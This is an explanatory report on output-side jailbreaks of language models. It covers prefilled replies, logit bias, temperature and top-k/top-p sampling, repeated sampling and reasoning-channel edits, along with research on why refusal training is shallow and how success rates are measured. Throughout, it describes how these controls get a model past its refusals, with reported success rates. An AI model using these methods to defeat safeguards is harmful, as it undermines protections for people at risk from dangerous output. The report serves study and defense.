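# Restricting control over how language models generate text: what it prevents, and why it cannot protect open-weight models

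## How a reply is generated, and who controls each step

A large language model continues a passage of text by computing which fragment is likely to come next. Developers build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude on these models and train them to decline harmful requests, such as for help with a weapon or a fraud. Most research on defeating that training concerns the wording of the request. But a user can also leave the request unchanged and interfere with the reply, by writing its first words or by changing how the software picks each word that follows. In this report, output-side manipulation means interfering with the reply in these ways. The defense against it is to withhold the controls that make it possible.

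Whether anyone can withhold control over text generation from users depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on a provider's servers, and users reach it only through the provider's interface (API). Anyone can download the trained parameters (weights) of an open-weight model and run it themselves.

### One reply, token by token

Models read and write tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for these two open-weight models.

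A conversation reaches the model as a single sequence of these tokens. The software first passes the messages through a chat template, which inserts special tokens to mark where each turn begins and whether it belongs to the user or the assistant. *Chat templates*, a documentation page from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, explains that a chat-trained model still only continues a sequence. After the user's last message, most templates add the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering.

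The network keeps no memory of the conversation. Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026) explain in *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* that the software resubmits all the earlier messages with every request. The "previous reply" that the model receives is therefore text that the software placed in the assistant's turn, and whoever assembles the sequence can put words there that the model never produced.

Once the sequence is ready, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

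$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. For example, if there were only three tokens, with logits 4, 2 and 1, their probabilities would be about 84%, 11% and 4%. If the first token begins a refusal and the second begins an answer, the model will probably refuse, but there is still about a one in nine chance that it begins an answer.

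Decoding is the procedure that turns these probabilities into text. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. More often the software draws a token at random, weighted by probability, and sampling parameters adjust the draw. Temperature makes the probabilities more or less even, top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to a chosen share. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the software then appends the chosen token to the sequence and the model scores the whole vocabulary again. These steps repeat until the model produces an end-of-sequence token or the reply reaches a length limit. In ordinary sampling the software never revises a token, so each choice becomes part of the model's input for all later ones.

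Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The same loop generates the reasoning and the answer in one sequence, with markers to separate them. In OpenAI's gpt-oss format, each message has a channel label that marks it as reasoning, a tool call or the answer that users see. The serving software, not the weights, determines whether a user can edit the reasoning. Of the three models that Brůna and colleagues tested (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Haiku 4.5), only DeepSeek V4 Flash came with an editable reasoning field. Someone who runs a model with Hugging Face's library can write the start of either the reasoning or the answer. Starting the answer closes the reasoning block, so the model cannot add to it.

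### Refusal training and jailbreaks

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the traditional method, which trains the model to comply fully or refuse outright depending on what the user seems to intend. They found this brittle. For example, OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about pyrotechnics, then refused a request for the same information in more openly suspicious words. For GPT-5, OpenAI based the training on whether the reply is safe instead of what the user seems to intend. Each reply now gets a reward equal to its safety score multiplied by its helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, so a plainly unsafe reply gets no reward, however helpful it is.

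Both kinds of training adjust the weights, which changes the probabilities. Neither adds a check between the logits and the text. An unwanted continuation becomes improbable, but its tokens stay in the vocabulary with some probability. Xu and colleagues likewise found that when an attack had made agreement the most probable opening for the model Vicuna-7B, tokens that begin a refusal were still among the most probable.

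Sampling many replies to the same request can produce the improbable ones. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2-7B, a small open-weight model, 50 plainly worded harmful requests. They used the default temperature of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. With one reply per request, an AI judge found no harmful answers. With 100 replies per request, it found at least one for half of the requests, and an informal manual check put the share at about 42%. The paper suggests that training may only make harmful replies less likely, but it treats this as a hypothesis because repeated sampling also yields more incoherent text, some of which can fool a judge.

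Getting past a model's refusal training is usually called a jailbreak. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic response to a forbidden request by submitting a modified version of it. In the paper's setup, the attacker works only on the input side, through a chat window, and cannot see the weights or alter the message history or the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions).

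The boundary can look thin. One family of attacks in Wei and colleagues' study instructs the model to open its reply with an agreeable phrase. That is still input-side manipulation, since the model has to generate the phrase and may decline. With a prefill, someone else places the phrase at the start of the reply and the model picks up after it. The notation in Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, makes the difference exact. The model assigns the next token a probability

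$$P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the request and $y_{<t}$ is the reply so far. Input-side manipulation changes $x$. A prefill fixes the first part of $y$, and the other output-side methods change how the software gets from the model's scores to the token $y_t$. An attacker can do both at once: *Strategic Deflection* (2025) describes attacks that alter the logits either instead of changing the prompt or on top of it.

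Researchers have studied output-side manipulation far less than prompt-based attacks. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) sorted the attacks in 932 security papers into 507 types. Jailbreaking by prompt and similar means accounted for 316 types and appeared in 712 papers, while what they call decoding and generation manipulation accounted for 6 types and appeared in 44 papers. Their category doesn't exactly match output-side manipulation as the term is used here, because it also includes methods that alter the network's internal activity while it runs.

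### What an attack success rate counts

Studies of jailbreaks report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer, as scored by a stated judge. The name is misleading, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out, because the figure counts goals reached and not attacks that worked. For $n$ requests with up to $K$ attempts at each, a common version is

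$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\,[\text{at least one of the } K \text{ replies to request } i \text{ passes the judge}]$$

The bracket counts as 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. So if the study allows 100 tries, an attack that succeeds only on the last one scores the same as an attack that succeeds on the first.

The number of attempts therefore matters a great deal. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. For $p$ = 1%, that is about 60% after 90 tries and 98% after 392. In 2023 Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for a method that varies the decoding settings, against 31% for one that searches for a suffix to add to the request. But they scored the first method on the best of 392 replies to each request and the second on a single reply. Chouldechova and colleagues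 liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

Changing how many replies each method is allowed can reverse their ranking. In tests on Vicuna-7B, Nguyen and colleagues found that repeatedly rewriting the request beat wrapping it in a fictional scenario, by 64% to 32%. When they allowed each method at most five replies per request, rewriting scored 16% and the fictional scenario 66%. The new rules also reduced the number of separate searches that rewriting could run, so the reply limit may not explain the whole change.

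The choice of judge can matter even more. In the same paper, translating requests into languages with little training data scored 96.0% when the judge was a keyword check, which counts any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. It scored 2.7% when an AI judge rated how specific and convincing the replies were. The authors read 50 of Vicuna's replies and found that 31 were just the request translated back into English.

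Using the same judge throughout does not fully solve this, because a judge can err in different directions on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models are equally vulnerable, with a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Yet the expected scores are 60% for one model and 46% for the other.

Chu and colleagues built a test of 160 supposedly forbidden requests. Models answered 80% to 94% of the requests in some categories without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found many that no reasonable policy would forbid, including a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. They judged that one of the ten requests on political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered.

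So a percentage is hard to interpret on its own, and percentages from different studies can't be compared without knowing the judge, the requests and the number of attempts behind each. Struppek and colleagues report these details adequately. They used 179 unambiguously harmful requests and 23 kinds of prefill, with five versions of each kind. In their main results, a reply counted only if two separate judge models both rated it harmful enough. They give one rate for the best single kind of prefill and another for an attacker who tries them all. They also sent every request 115 times with no prefill, to match the number of attempts that attacker makes.

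### The control points

The generation loop offers five places at which someone can act on the reply without touching the request.

- **The opening text.** Whoever builds the token sequence can put a prefill at the start of the assistant's turn.
- **The logits.** Software can raise or lower chosen tokens' scores before the softmax. When an interface offers this as a setting, it is called logit bias.
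- **The selection rule.** This covers the choice between greedy decoding and sampling, the sampling parameters, and how many replies to draw.
- **The permitted format.** Constrained decoding rules out any token that would break a required format, such as a JSON schema (a template for machine-readable data).
- **The reasoning stage.** Text placed there, or an instruction to skip the stage, changes what the model reads when it begins its answer.

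All five have ordinary uses. Hugging Face recommends prefilling for getting replies in the right form, and programmers use constrained decoding when another program has to read the output. In each case the model computes its scores as usual and the software around it handles every other step, so whoever runs that software controls those steps.

| Control point | Hosted model | Open-weight model on the user's own machine |
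|---|---|---|
| Opening text | Provider, which may accept or ignore a prefill | User, who writes the sequence directly |
| Logits | Provider, which may offer a limited logit bias | User, who can change any score |
| Selection rule | Provider, which may expose some sampling parameters | User, who can set any parameter or write a new rule |
| Permitted format | Provider runs the constraint; the user may supply the format | User, who can impose any format or none |
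| Reasoning stage | Provider, which may hide it or make it editable | User, who can write, edit or skip it |

The columns describe two ways of reaching a model, and one model can appear in both. DeepSeek V4 Flash has public weights, but Brůna and colleagues attacked it through its developer's API, where the developer's software decided what they could edit. Someone who downloads the weights can run them without that software. Struppek and colleagues add that a local user can also switch off the separate filters that providers use to screen requests and replies. OpenAI acknowledges in its model card that after release it cannot add protections against determined attackers or revoke their access.

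The provider controls everything in the table for a hosted model, while the user controls it all for a downloaded one. How much harm does a provider prevent by withholding these controls from users, and what, if anything, can replace that restriction once the weights are public?

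## Why a model continues a reply that starts with agreement

### What a prefill changes

A prefill takes the first few choices of a reply away from the model. Here $x$ again stands for the request and $y_t$ for the token at position $t$ of the reply. The attacker fixes the first $k$ tokens, written $\hat{y}_{1:k}$, and the model generates the next one from

$$y_{k+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})$$

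Everything else, including the request, the weights and the decoding rule, is the same as for an ordinary reply.

A simplified example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model has only two ways to open its reply to a harmful request. It opens with a refusal 98% of the time and with agreement 2% of the time. After agreement, harmful content follows with probability 0.9. After a refusal, it follows with probability 0.01, because the model occasionally declines and then answers anyway. If the model writes its own opening, the chance of harm is

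$$0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.01 \approx 2.8\%$$

If an attacker writes the agreement, only the 0.9 applies, so the chance of harm is 90%. The model's strong tendency to refuse no longer matters, because the model doesn't generate the start of the reply.

A developer could make this model safer by making agreement rarer, or by making harm less likely once the reply has begun with agreement. In ordinary use the two approaches can look almost the same:

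| Model | Chance of opening with agreement | Chance of harm after agreement | Harm, model writes the opening | Harm, attacker forces agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 90% | 2.8% | 90% |
| Trained to agree less often | 0.2% | 90% | 1.2% | 90% |
| Trained to turn back after agreeing | 2% | 5% | 1.1% | 5% |

The last two models would be hard to tell apart in a test that lets each model write its own opening. Real openings vary in length and wording, so no single figure like 90% covers them all. But the example raises the question researchers went on to study: which of the two probabilities does refusal training change?

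### Priming attacks

A well-known line of attacks in 2023 tried to make models open with agreement by changing the input. A program searched for a string of characters that, when added to the request, made agreement the likely opening. This search could take one to two hours per request. In *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*, Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023) pointed out that an attacker who runs the model doesn't need the search. The attacker only needs to be able to get the model's next-token prediction for any sequence, including one in which the attacker has already written the start of the assistant's turn. Vega and colleagues called this method a priming attack.

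The team used a Llama 2 model without refusal training to write openings for 485 harmful requests, which took seconds per request. They compared openings that only stated agreement with openings that also included part of the answer's first sentence. They reasoned that a model would be less likely to switch to a refusal mid-sentence.

One of the authors read the replies from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and counted 0.4% as harmful without an attack, 35% after plain agreement and 91% after the unfinished sentence. Llama Guard, an AI judge, rated only 66% as harmful after the unfinished sentence. The authors think it gave too much weight to apologetic phrases in replies that were otherwise harmful. Vicuna-7B, whose refusal training was weaker, gave harmful replies about 85% of the time with either opening.

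These figures count compliance, which isn't always useful to an attacker. Vega and colleagues noticed that some successful attacks produced only information that was very general or possibly wrong, but they did not measure how often this happened.

### Shallow safety training

The priming results showed that refusal training did little once a reply had begun with agreement. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that this is because the training is shallow. It mainly changes the model's probabilities for the first few tokens of a reply, which is enough to produce a basic refusal, and leaves the probabilities for later tokens much as they were.

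The researchers first measured how uniform refusals are. Given 330 harmful instructions, the Llama 2-7B chat model opened with one of two stock phrases 96.1% of the time, and a Gemma-7B chat model used a single phrase 96.7% of the time. The researchers then reversed the prefill attack, starting the reply with a refusal instead of agreement. They tested this on the base versions of the two models, which have learned to continue text but have had no refusal training. Without a prefill, the Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and the Gemma base model to 85.4%, as judged by GPT-4. With the most effective of five refusal phrases, those rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%.

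So a base model has already learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal. Training can make a model look safe just by making such an opening likely, without changing anything that comes later. To see whether developers' training had taken this shortcut, the team compared each chat model with its base version one token at a time. They used harmful answers that a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo had written to the same instructions. At each position, both versions received the request and the answer so far, and the team measured how far their predictions for the next token differed. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

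$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the chat model gives to token $i$ and $q_i$ is the base model's. It is zero when the two predictions match. If the chat model gives a refusal 98% and agreement 2%, while the base model gives them 10% and 90%, the divergence is about 2.2.

For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later. After those first tokens, the chat model's predictions were close to those of a model with no refusal training.

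Prefills had the effect we would expect from this pattern. When the team started the Llama 2 chat model's reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model produced harmful content for 42.1% of the instructions. Ten tokens raised that to 51.5% and forty to 57.0%, so the first five tokens accounted for most of the effect.

Qi and colleagues trace the shallowness to how developers train models. In one stage, the model imitates example replies that people have written, and people don't naturally write a reply that starts to give dangerous instructions and then refuses. In another stage, the model generates its own replies and receives rewards for good ones. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no penalty for what it would have written next. The paper gives an extreme case. Write a harmful answer as $h$, with first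 token $h_1$ and remainder $h_{>1}$. Its probability is

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can bring this probability to zero by making the first factor zero, even if the second stays at 1. The model would then never give the answer on its own, but would always give it if someone supplied the first token.

Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, training the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples raised its harmfulness rate from 1.5% to 87.9% after six training steps, and its predictions shifted most at the first few tokens. In the second, training a model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn to a refusal made prefills much less effective.

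Those experiments used models from 2023 and early 2024, but later measurements show a similar weakness. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) studied *direct preference optimization*, a common training method in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. It compared the standard version with one that presents the training in stages, and measured how strongly each lowered the probability of unsafe tokens at each position. Between positions 20 and 100, the staged version's effect was 2.7 times that of the standard version, averaged over three models, though the standard version still had some effect.

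How much protection remains after a prefill varies by model. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, compared Vicuna-13B with a related model that had no safety training, and found that Vicuna's safety training did not help against prefills. With six prefilled tokens, an AI judge scored attacks on Vicuna-13B at 91.3%, but attacks on the similarly sized Llama 2-13B at only 17.7%. Safety training therefore tends to be "shallow", but some training still has an effect further into the reply.

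### What happens inside the model

A model that answers a harmful request after a prefill might have failed to detect the harm, or it might have detected it and answered anyway. To find out which, Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, studied the model's internal state, the long list of numbers that the network computes at each token on the way to its prediction. Kwon trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the state at the last token of the request. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe gave a randomly chosen harmful request a higher harm score than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

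Kwon then began each reply with a short agreeable phrase. Refusals nearly disappeared on the four small models, and fell steeply on two larger ones:

| Model | Parameters | Refusal rate, no prefill | Refusal rate, with prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 billion | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 1.00 | 0.00 |
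| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| Phi-3-medium | 14 billion | 1.00 | 0.15 |

The prefill did not change the harm signal at the request at all. It could not have, because the state at each token in these models depends only on that token and the ones before it, and the prefill comes after the request. As Kwon acknowledges, this follows from the design of the network and is not an experimental finding.

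The probe also measures how strong the signal was. The requests that Qwen2.5-1.5B answered under attack had an average harm score of 0.975, against 0.055 for harmless requests, so the model had a strong signal of harm for requests it still answered. After a weaker opening, the model refused 41 requests and answered 29, which allowed a more informative comparison. Requests with higher harm scores were somewhat more likely to be refused (0.63 to 0.72 on the same scale, depending on the layer of the network). With only 70 requests, this is moderate evidence, but it suggests that the harm signal contributes to refusal and that a strong opening outweighs it.

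**Where in the reply refusal fails.** Kwon next tried to restore refusal by adding the harm signal to the model's internal state at chosen positions in the prefill and the 18 tokens after it. Adding the signal throughout this window restored refusal for 41% of harmful requests, and adding it only to the first half restored refusal for 42%. Adding it only to the second half restored 6%, even at double strength, and adding it only at the position where the reply begins restored 9%.

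The "first half" in this result is only the prefill and about seven generated tokens, not half of a full answer. The prefill matters most. When Kwon added the signal only to generated tokens, refusal returned in at most 3% of cases. Part of the effect comes from disturbing the network at all. In a related test, the harm signal restored refusal for 48% of requests, while random changes of the same size restored it for 14% on average.

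A fuller intervention worked better. Kwon measured the average difference between the model's state early in an ordinary refusal and its state early in an attacked reply, then added that difference to the model's state during new attacks. This restored refusal for 74% of requests not used in the measurement, while a random change of equal size restored none. The harm signal is evidently only part of what separates a refusal from an answer.

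The prefill might work by suppressing a safety mechanism that refusal training built, or the model might just be continuing the text in front of it, as any language model does. To distinguish these explanations, Kwon blocked parts of the model's attention, the operation by which a network draws on earlier tokens as it processes a new one. Blocking attention from the early generated tokens to the prefill raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal rate from 3% to 24% and cut the share of replies with harmful instructions from 51% to 18%. Blocking the same amount of attention to other parts of the sequence, or blocking attention to the prefill later in the reply, had almost no effect.

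Kwon then repeated the experiment on the base version of the model, which has no refusal training that a prefill could suppress. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. On the 7-billion-parameter base model, it fell from 68% to 30%, compared with 66% for the control. Since the base models depend on the prefill in the same way, most of the prefill's influence must come from ordinary continuation.

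Refusal training still has an effect when the model cannot attend to the prefill. The trained model often went back to refusing, while the base model's text just stopped being useful. The trained model also moved about eight times as much of the freed probability onto refusal tokens as the base model did. Kwon could not establish whether this small pull toward refusal comes from a mechanism that the prefill had been suppressing, or is just the model's default behavior when it has no opening to follow.

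The study has limits. Kwon is an independent researcher and the sole author. Most of the models have fewer than 4 billion parameters, and Kwon ran the full set of interventions on only two of them, so the mechanism may differ in the largest models. On the trained 7-billion-parameter model, blocking attention to the prefill did not clearly bring refusals back, but it still reduced harmful content.

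Kwon counted refusals by matching replies against a list of phrases, which can miscount, so Kwon also checked 50 attacked replies per model. Of the 48 replies from Qwen2.5-1.5B that were not refusals, 45 contained harmful content, so its drop in refusals reflects real compliance. After Kwon added the harm signal, many of the replies that still did not count as refusals were harmless deflections, so the 42% probably understates how often the model behaved safely.

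**How the signals change during the prefill.** In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) translated the internal states of four open-weight models, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, into words from each model's vocabulary. They tracked how strongly these states pointed toward words of refusal and words about harm through the reply. Both signals weakened as the prefill went on. By its end, the refusal signal had dropped to the level typical of harmless requests, but the harm signal was still above that level and stayed detectable as the model generated its answer.

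This fits with Kwon's result. Kwon found that the harm signal was unchanged, but measured it at the request, which the prefill can't affect. Yang and colleagues measured it in the reply, where it was weaker. They also found that the refusal signal recovered more strongly in attacks that failed.

Restoring the lost refusal signal during the prefill and the rest of the reply tests whether its loss causes the compliance. On the same four models, this reduced the success of short prefills on one set of harmful requests from 65–83% to at most 3.8%. Random changes left success between 34.5% and 49.5% on three of the models. On the fourth, Gemma 4 E4B, they worked almost as well as restoring the signal, so the result there doesn't show that the refusal signal in particular was responsible.

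Other work helps explain how a signal of harm can persist without a refusal. *HARC* (2026) found that harm and refusal correspond to nearly separate directions in some layers, so one can be active without the other. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn into the middle of harmful replies. The model's internal state at that marker separated harmful from harmless text far more clearly than its state at the last ordinary token, and the separation improved as the reply went on. Information about harm was therefore still present deep in the reply, but it had little effect on the model's ordinary next-token predictions.

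### Is it "self-consistency"?

A common explanation is that language models tend to be consistent with what they have already written. Kien Do, a developer at the security company Trend Micro, explains prefill attacks this way. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) argue in *Sockpuppetting* that a refusal may be the most likely continuation of a harmful request, but once the model has agreed to the request, the most likely continuation is an answer. They attribute this to the coherence that models learn from ordinary text before any refusal training. Their argument draws on Wei and colleagues, who had proposed that jailbreaks exploit a conflict between a model's capabilities and its safety goals.

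The evidence supports self-consistency if the term means only that coherent text tends to follow coherent text. Kwon's base models had no refusal training, yet their replies still depended on the prefill. The same tendency worked in favor of safety in the experiment with refusal phrases, where base models that began with a refusal mostly went on refusing.

Several results count against a stronger meaning that the term can suggest, that a model which has agreed is then committed to its promise. Kwon tried one opening that introduced a harmless piece of trivia and agreed to nothing, and another that agreed but began a poem. The model refused at most 7% of the harmful requests after either one, so an opening can prevent a refusal without agreeing to the request. The poem opening also produced no harmful instructions, compared with 47% for the attack, so agreement alone was not enough to produce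 harm. The model's continuation depended on the text that the opening had started.

The format of the opening also matters. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with openings that expressed the same agreement in different formats. Changing only the format raised the success rate on Qwen3-8B from 60.4% to 97.3%, but the same change lowered it slightly on Llama-3.1-8B, from 77.1% to 72.5%. A commitment to help would be equally strong in both formats, so it would not explain these differences. They suggest that models may be less likely to continue openings that look too unlike their own usual style, which would fit with each model continuing familiar patterns of text.

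Models can also refuse after a reply that starts with agreement. On Gemma-7B, the best opening in that study succeeded only 23.1% of the time. In a related experiment that searched for more effective openings, Gemma often produced the first line of an answer and then refused. All three models sometimes did this, but Gemma did it by far the most. Gemma models aren't reliably resistant, however. In tests by Yang and colleagues, short prefills succeeded against the newer Gemma 4 E4B more than 80% of the time.

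Xue and colleagues showed that a few examples can make a model much more likely to reverse after it starts by agreeing. They placed sample exchanges before the harmful request in which the assistant began by agreeing and then refused with a "however". On one set of harmful requests, this cut the success rate of prefills against Vicuna-13B from 91.3% to 4.0%, according to an AI judge. Examples of plain refusals reduced it only to 86.0%. The prefills expressed the same level of agreement in every case, but the preceding text differed in whether it made a reversal a likely next step.

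The examples worked less well on some models, and prefills still succeeded 63.1% of the time against Mistral-7B. The examples also made most of the models refuse many harmless requests. The authors suspect that training text rarely contains sentences that agree and then reverse.

Grammar may be another reason a model continues a reply it has started. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal steps of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku during a jailbreak that tricked it into starting to give dangerous instructions. They concluded that it kept going because of pressure to follow the rules of syntax and grammar. The jailbreak used only the request, with no prefill, so this is only indirect evidence about prefilled replies. It fits the finding that an unfinished sentence was much more effective than plain agreement against Llama 2.

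## Changing token probabilities, sampling and format

A prefill puts words into the reply. Other output-side controls let the user change the output without adding text, by making the token probabilities more even, sampling many replies, adding to chosen tokens' logits or ruling tokens out.

Suppose a model is about to start its reply to a harmful request and has only two tokens to choose from. One begins a refusal and has a logit of 5. The other begins an agreement and has a logit of 1. The softmax function gives agreement a probability of

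$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{5}+e^{1}} \approx 1.8\%$$

Each control changes that figure differently:

| What the user sets | Agreement in one reply | At least one agreement in 20 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 0% |
| Plain sampling (temperature 1) | 1.8% | 30% |
| Temperature 2 | 11.9% | 92% |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 1.8% | 30% |
| Top-p with p = 0.9 | 0% | 0% |
| Logit bias of +6 on agreement | 88% | Nearly 100% |
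| A format that rules out the refusal token | 100% | 100% |

The example covers only the first token, and a reply that opens by agreeing may not go on to give a harmful answer. With a bias of +6, about 79% of replies are harmful if harm follows agreement 90% of the time, but only about 4% are harmful if the model usually returns to refusing and harm follows agreement 5% of the time.

### Temperature, top-k and top-p

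Temperature, written $T$, divides every logit before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At temperature 2, the gap of 4 between the two logits shrinks to 2, and agreement rises from 1.8% to 11.9%. At temperature 0.5, the gap grows to 8 and agreement falls to 0.03%. Software usually treats a temperature of 0 as greedy decoding.

Temperature never changes how tokens rank by probability, so agreement can't become more likely than refusal in the example, however high the user sets it. In a real vocabulary, agreement also has to share the extra probability with thousands of tokens that make no sense at that point. If there are 1,000 of these, each with a logit of −8, their combined probability is 0.2% at temperature 1. At temperature 2 it is 57%, while agreement rises only to 5.1%. A high temperature therefore makes the model less likely to refuse, but also less likely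 to write a coherent answer.

Top-k and top-p have different effects on a confident refusal. With p set to 0.9, top-p keeps only the refusal token, because that token has 98.2% of the probability. With k set to 2, top-k also keeps the second most likely token, however improbable it is.

Temperature and top-p also interact. At temperature 2, the refusal token's share is 88.1%, below the 90% top-p threshold. If the software applies temperature first, top-p also keeps the agreement token, whose probability rises from zero to 11.9%.

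### Repeated sampling

A user who can draw many replies doesn't need a high chance of success on each one. In the example, 20 replies include at least one agreement about 30% of the time at temperature 1 and 92% of the time at temperature 2. A user can do this without any special control, as long as the decoding has some randomness and they can send the same request again.

Huang and colleagues drew attention to these settings as a safety weakness in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023). They ran each request unchanged under 49 decoding settings and generated eight replies with each setting. One model picked the most harmful-looking of the 392 replies, and a second, similarly trained model judged whether it was harmful. This procedure produced the 89% success rate on Llama 2-13B. They concluded that models were more vulnerable under some settings than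 others, and suggested that developers had unintentionally fitted safety training to the default settings.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 chat models, but drew 49 replies under each setting to separate the effect of the setting from the effect of trying many times. With a single reply per request, the success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. With the best of 49 replies, it rose with temperature, k and p.

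They traced the difference to how the chances of success were spread across requests. At a higher temperature, many requests became less likely to succeed, but more of the requests that had almost never succeeded now had a small chance. For example, if two requests out of ten always succeed and eight never do, the success rate is 20% whether each request gets one reply or 49. If a higher temperature gives all ten requests a 20% chance, one reply per request still succeeds 20% of the time on average, but after 49 tries nearly every request has succeeded at least once.

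Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the attack worked because Huang and colleagues combined varied output with many attempts, not because of the decoding settings themselves.

Plain repetition can rival much more elaborate attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 high-temperature replies from Llama 2-7B for each of the 160 requests in Chu and colleagues' test, and for 83% of the requests at least one reply succeeded. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original test had scored 88% on that model, and many of the others had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, and many of the requests were barely harmful, so the 83% figure is a poor measure of danger. But it suggests that an attack scored on its best of 50 attempts should be expected to beat 50 plain attempts.

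Repeated sampling also strengthens attacks that change the request. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) added it to existing methods that search for an effective prompt. Success rates rose by up to 37 percentage points for the same amount of computing, and the combined attacks could match the original success rates with as little as a hundredth of the computing. Most of the computing goes into the search. In one well-known method, generating the final reply takes less than 0.01% of the total. An attacker can therefore stop the search early, with a prompt that works only occasionally, and generate more replies from it.

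### Why studies of temperature disagree

Later studies of temperature have found small or mixed effects. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request five times at each of four temperatures, and an AI judge labeled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The five labels differed for 7.8% of requests on average at temperature 0 and for 19.4% at temperature 1. Yet full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0% of replies. Larsen suggests this may be because high-temperature replies are less coherent and fail to address the request, in which case the low figure wouldn't mean the models were safer.

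Much of the inconsistency was in responses to requests whose harm is debatable. By Larsen's measure, 89% of the copyright-related requests were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of those about self-harm. Some of the inconsistency had causes other than the models' sampling. Small differences in how graphics chips round numbers can change a reply even at temperature 0, and the judge sometimes gave different labels to identical text.

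Larsen also estimated how many tries an attacker would need. Among the combinations of model and request that produced full compliance at least once in 20 replies, the median was two tries. This median covers only 454 of the 3,504 combinations, and it would almost certainly exclude a request that succeeds once in a thousand tries.

When the attacker also changes the request, the effect of temperature depends on the attack. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, ran three prompt-based attacks on Llama 2-7B. One attack's success rate rose from 2% at temperature 0 to 20% at temperature 1, while another's showed no clear trend. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Strong but Brittle*, tested attacks that already succeeded against reasoning models most of the time, and found that varying the temperature from 0 to 1.6 made only a marginal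 difference.

The two-token example suggests that the effect of temperature depends on which token is more likely to begin with. A higher temperature makes the less likely token more likely. This helps the attacker when refusal has a logit of 5 and agreement has 1. But if a prompt has already reversed those scores, raising the temperature to 2 lowers the chance of agreement from 98.2% to 88.1%. An attack that already works has little to gain from more randomness, and its output may become less coherent.

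The studies also count different things. Larsen's compliance figure is a share of individual replies, while Huang and colleagues reported the best of hundreds of replies. As the replication showed, the same change in temperature can raise the second figure sharply while leaving the first flat. Many published results can't be reconciled this way because most jailbreak papers neither fix the temperature nor report it, according to *The Great Pretender* (2026).

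### Searching for harmful replies under top-k and top-p

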